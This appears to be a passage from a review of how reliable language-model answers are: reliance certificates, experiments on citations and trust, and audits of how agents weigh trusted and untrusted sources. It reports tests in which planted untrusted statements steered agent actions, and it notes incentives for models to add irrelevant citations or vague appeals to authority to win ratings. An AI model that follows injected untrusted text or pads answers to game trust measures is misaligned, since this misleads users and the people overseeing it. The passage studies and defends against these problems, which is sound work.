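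Suppose a language model writes a research report that recommends a supplier based on price, delivery times and safety record. The report also gives the year the company was founded, but cites no source for it. A strict weakest-link rule would grade the whole report by the founding year, although no plausible year would change the recommendation. An unsourced safety record should count heavily because the recommendation depends on it.

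Careless weighting brings back the problem with averages. If the safety record accounts for 20% of the weight and gets a 0 while everything else gets a 3, the weighted average is still 2.4. It's safer to identify the inputs that could change the decision and take the lowest grade among them. The current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) does something similar. Its level 3 for input data requires only the significant data to be acceptably accurate, while level 4 requires this of all the data.

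The 2024 version also drops the single score. It assesses five factors for how people developed the model and six for how they used it on a particular occasion. It advises against combining the factors and encourages managers to set a minimum for each. NASA had previously used a weighted average in the drafts and the lowest score in 2008.

NASA suggests deciding how much rigour a simulation needs with a five-by-five grid that rates the consequences of a decision and the simulation's influence on it. If the simulation is the only information available, NASA's standard should apply in full even when the consequences are moderate, such as a minor injury. If the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system, managers have discretion even when the consequences could be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, an answer that tells a lawyer which judgments to read needs fewer checks than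 one that goes straight into a filing.

The comparison with language models is only an analogy. In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) states that the approach should suit most AI models that predict how a real system will behave, but may be less applicable to chatbots. The handbook does not cover generative AI tools. One of NASA's rules would still help when the questions shift. If analysts use a simulation outside the range in which they validated it, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect on the results.

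### A certificate for recommendations

Calibration is impossible when nobody can establish which answers were correct, as with many recommendations. For these cases, Vardi and Sedoc propose a reliance certificate, which tests how widely a recommendation holds. The certificate applies to choices between two options and has four tiers of tests. The examples in the table assume a question about managers.

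| Tier | What the tester asks | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The identical question, repeatedly | Managers | No Warrant |
| T1 | The same decision in another form, such as with the options swapped or "better" changed to "worse" | Managers | No Warrant |
| T2 | A narrower question | HR managers | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related question | All employees, or HR employees | Basic Warrant |

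A recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant. Otherwise, the earliest tier in which it changes sets the category, even if the results in later tiers are good.

A change in T2 or T3 is not necessarily an error. A model might recommend a tablet for college students in general and a laptop for engineering students, and both could be sensible. Under Conditional Warrant, a person should therefore settle which case applies before acting. Under Basic Warrant, they should be wary of extending the recommendation beyond the original question. Under No Warrant, they still have to find a reason to rely on the recommendation at all.

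The rule is strict because one change is enough to fail a tier. Vardi and Sedoc repeated each question ten times for T0. A model that chose the same option 95% of the time would fail that tier in about 40% of cases. They also used about four versions for T1 and eight each for T2 and T3. Testing more versions would reveal more changes, so the category depends partly on how many the tester tries. Testing too few can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is.

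Another language model wrote the versions. Vardi and Sedoc did not screen the T2 and T3 versions, but they kept a T1 version with a similar context substituted only if software rated the new context close in meaning to the original. They then asked 18 people to compare 24 of the versions with the original questions. For 23 of the 24, a majority agreed with the intended tier. Individual ratings matched the intended tier less often for T1 (78.5%) than for T2 (97.9%), which suggests that some versions meant to preserve the decision may have altered it slightly. If so, a model that changed its recommendation on one of them would have failed T1 unfairly.

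Seven models answered 100 questions on everyday and professional choices. The number of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 81 (Llama-3.1-8B), and the number with Strong Warrant ranged from 9 (GPT-4.1 nano) to 36 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The certificate therefore depends heavily on the model, although Vardi and Sedoc regard warrant itself as a property of the recommendation.

A further 40 questions, in ten sets of four, tested whether the categories meant what they should. Each set had one question for each category, which experts had written or reviewed before any model saw it. For all six models tested, the average assigned category rose or stayed level as the experts' category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, which got No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions. The share of questions on which the certificate exactly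 matched the experts' category ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This test also provides some evidence about the quality of the recommendations. The experts had named the better option for 30 of the questions, and on these, every recommendation with a certificate above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. The main text doesn't report how often the recommendations with No Warrant also matched it, so it is unclear how much more accurate the recommendations above No Warrant were than the models' recommendations overall.

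The other main test compared the certificates with human opinion. About 21 people answered each of the 100 questions, and Vardi and Sedoc measured their consensus as

c = |n₁ − n₂| ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who chose each option. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Stronger warrant went with greater consensus for all seven models, and the association was significant for six, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. For five models, adding the certificate to the model's stated confidence also significantly improved the prediction of consensus. Asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence, yet their recommendations changed in both T0 and T1.

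Using T3 to separate Basic from Strong Warrant did not significantly improve the prediction of consensus for any model. But each model had at most 14 recommendations in the Basic category, so the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference.

Consensus among people doesn't establish that an answer is correct. When Vardi and Sedoc asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, participants split 14 to 8, a consensus of only 0.273, although the evidence is much less divided. People can also agree on a misconception, and a model that learned it from their writing would probably get a strong certificate. The association between certificates and consensus shows that the certificate tracks something people also respond to, such as how one-sided a choice looks.

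The certificate doesn't examine sources or dates, so a model that had firmly learned the old rule on court deference would probably pass T0 and T1, and might well give the same answer about a particular agency in T2. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything, and suggest first testing candidate models on varied questions to see whether their categories differ. They also don't offer the certificate as a rule for action. The same category may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but not for an irreversible one. L represents this difference in the threshold rule.

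## Do people and software agents respond correctly to these signals?

The threshold rule assumes that whoever acts on an answer uses the results of the checks well. For a person, this means relying more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. A signal that raises or lowers trust in every answer equally doesn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. To show that a signal works, an experiment must include both correct and wrong answers and record what people decide, but many experiments record only how much people say they trust an answer.

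### Citations and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. After ChatGPT answered, software searched Google for pages relevant to the text and added them as citations. Some participants instead saw web addresses found for other people's questions.

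The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but a 0.13-point effect could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

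Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people may check when they already have doubts. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citations. Seeing a random address didn't noticeably lower their ratings of later answers.

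In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invented or broken links did so as much as valid ones. The effect on trust varied by topic and was significant for only three of the nine. An invented link on the right topic may be harder to spot than a link taken from someone else's question, which could explain why Ding and colleagues found a difference between good and bad links.

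People who check sources professionally can be just as trusting. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 41.5% of researchers copy reference entries without checking them and that 76.7% of peer reviewers don't check references thoroughly. It also reports that the same incorrect reference appeared in 16 papers.

### Sources and decisions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the decisions of 308 people answering difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong, and then gave their own. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

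| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without an explanation, sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is the correct response. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. But the gains were modest, since someone who always agreed with Theta would have scored 50%. Kim and colleagues had also chosen unusually misleading questions, ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

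The best display depends on how often the system is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored 69% with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. They would have scored 90% by always agreeing with Theta, so people can also lose accuracy by distrusting a good system.

Participants opened at least one source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them. If unopened sources had no effect, people who opened one must have agreed with wrong answers about 42% of the time, compared with 78% when there were no sources. This is plausible, because 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. The sources were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so opening one could reveal the error. They would have been much less useful if they had repeated the error,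 as an outdated legal summary would.

Sources also made people more confident in their own wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of their answers were correct.

Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil example, the wrong explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so this result depends on very few examples.

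### Uncertainty labels and visible workings

Li and Aral also tested highlighting text in orange where the model's confidence was low and in green where it was high. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share, even when some of the text was green. Participants who saw it also clicked less and spent less time on the results. The experiment can't show whether highlighting improved their judgment, because it measured trust in the same answers and didn't test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

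Wording that expresses doubt might encourage people to check sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer included this phrase and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers with a relevant source and 16% of answers with an unrelated one.

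However, the study had only six participants, and its figures imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with an unrelated source but only 62% of those with a relevant one. This difference is hard to explain, since they had to click a button to examine the source.

In real conversations, the association between expressions of uncertainty and checking is much weaker. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. A language model classified 28.7% of the replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of replies that asked for support to replies that moved on was 10% higher. The same ratio for replies that disputed the answer was 4% higher. The records don't show whether anyone opened a source, and asking a chatbot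 "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same model.

A more detailed display lets readers see how a system reached a figure. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for questions about website visits. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandon their carts. Moving the mouse over the figure shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout. Readers can see from this that 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, not of only those who put something in a cart.

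Two experiments tested the display with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was correct, and participants rated claims with the display as more accurate than claims with no explanation. The second included errors, and participants rated the incorrect claims as less accurate with the display than with program code or no explanation. Both results are in the desired direction, but they come from separate experiments with only about 30 people per condition. The experiments also measured perceived accuracy, not decisions. Users of a policy research assistant in *Learning from AVA* (2026) said that page-level citations and explained refusals helped them judge when to rely on it, but this evidence is self-reported.

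None of these trials displayed a validity interval or a stability score, so they give little guidance on how to present either. The results for green highlighting suggest that even a favourable score could lower trust. A sentence such as "The Supreme Court overruled this rule on 28 June 2024" may work better than a freshness score because the reader can see exactly what is wrong.

### How agents respond to a source's authority

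A software agent that chooses its own actions also has to decide which information to act on. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this correctly. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's input contains her address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients. An agent that chooses the right address may still be vulnerable to the note, because it might take the recipient from the note if the directory result were missing.

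In their audit, the researchers checked three decisions in each of 450 tasks: which tool the model used and what it entered in two of the tool's fields. They added one statement to the model's input and labelled it either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. They changed only this source label, keeping the task, the statement, its position and the policy on which sources to follow the same. Some statements supported the correct decision, and others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items" when the user wanted an exchange.

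Changing the label changed 1.7% of decisions when the statement supported the correct choice and 5.4% when it competed with it. A change is not necessarily an error, since a model should give a trusted statement more weight. The error rates show more clearly whether the models ignored untrusted statements:

| Model | Errors, no added statement | Errors, untrusted competing statement | Errors, trusted competing statement | Decisions changed by the label |
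|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 14.7% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

Untrusted statements raised the models' overall error rate from 6.7% (first column) to 9.5% (second column), so the models did not simply ignore them. Qwen3-30B made almost as many errors with an untrusted statement as with a trusted one, so the label made little difference to it. Llama responded to the label much more and made only slightly more errors with an untrusted statement than with none. Llama's higher error rate with a trusted statement is harder to judge, because following a trusted source that contradicts the other evidence isn't clearly a mistake.

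Liao and colleagues also measured how much a competing statement reduced four models' support for the correct choice. A statement labelled trusted lowered the log-odds score by 2.08 and one labelled untrusted lowered it by 1.10, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect.

In another test, the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with the full input, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again once the unauthorised information was also removed. For example, a user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly entered two. It entered four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. While the authorisation was present, checking only the final action would not have revealed the model's dependence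 on the old preference.

These rates come from tasks designed to contain conflicting information, so they don't show how often agents make such errors in ordinary use. The main tests also covered only open models, none of which are current leading systems. Text labels are easier to test than the sources real agents draw on, such as search results or stored memories, and models might respond to those differently.

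### Instructions compared with rules in software

A prompt can make an agent respect provenance by stating which sources it may follow. Liao and colleagues ran their test with and without such a policy. The policy reduced errors with untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral improved most, from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek didn't improve.

But the policy didn't make the models much better at distinguishing sources. It also reduced errors with trusted competing statements, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and the label changed about as many decisions with the policy (5.4%) as without it (5.1%). The policy seems to have made the models more careful about competing information in general. Similarly, the small model described earlier labelled documents as outdated but still followed them.

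Developers can instead enforce the rule in the software around the model. In the email example, code could accept a recipient only if the address matches the directory's entry for Alice, and otherwise stop the email and ask the user. The code would reject an address from the untrusted note, however strongly it had influenced the model. Software can also keep unauthorised information out of the model's input. Removing old versions of facts from an agent's memory worked well in Murshed's tests.

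Liao and colleagues did not test enforcement in code, so their results don't show how the two approaches compare on the same tasks. The rules in the medical billing software described earlier produced fewer wrong approvals but also fewer correct outcomes, which gives some idea of the trade-off.

A rule in code also needs reliable information about where each value came from. If software copies an address from the note into the directory, the address will pass the check. Some judgments, such as whether three studies justify a recommendation, are hard to write as rules. A developer can leave these to the model and use code to restrict what it can do with the result.

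### When a measure becomes a target

Developers can improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They often train models on people's preferences, so if people prefer answers with citations, training can teach models to add them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from users who compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. It estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means answers with more of a feature tended to win more often.

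The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These results are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes, so they measured the incentive to add irrelevant citations, not how a model would respond to it. Ding and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that citations can raise trust without raising accuracy. Software added the citations to finished answers, so the citations couldn't have made the answers more accurate, yet ratings rose by about 0.4 points.

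A system can also sound well sourced without giving any sources. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers used wording that appeared to invoke research, experts or another authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about two thirds of the phrases in a small sample did invoke an authority, and the saved conversations had lost some of the original links. Biswas and Lin warn that if a transparency score counted such phrases as evidence, a developer could raise the score by having the model mention experts more often.

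Buyers can also misread stability. Of the three models Wang tested on company filings, Qwen3-8B gave stable answers most often, but its stable answers were correct less often than the other models'. A buyer who chose Qwen3-8B for its stability would still get the most accurate of the three overall, but would be wrong to trust its stable answers more than the others'.

A change to one model can also make its errors more consistent. Reasoning before answering did this in Althoubi's tests, although it also made the models more accurate. A tester who had calibrated a stability score on a model's direct answers could no longer use the same threshold, because a larger share of the remaining errors would pass. After any change meant to improve a measure, the tester should therefore check on a fresh set of labelled answers whether passing the measure still predicts correctness.
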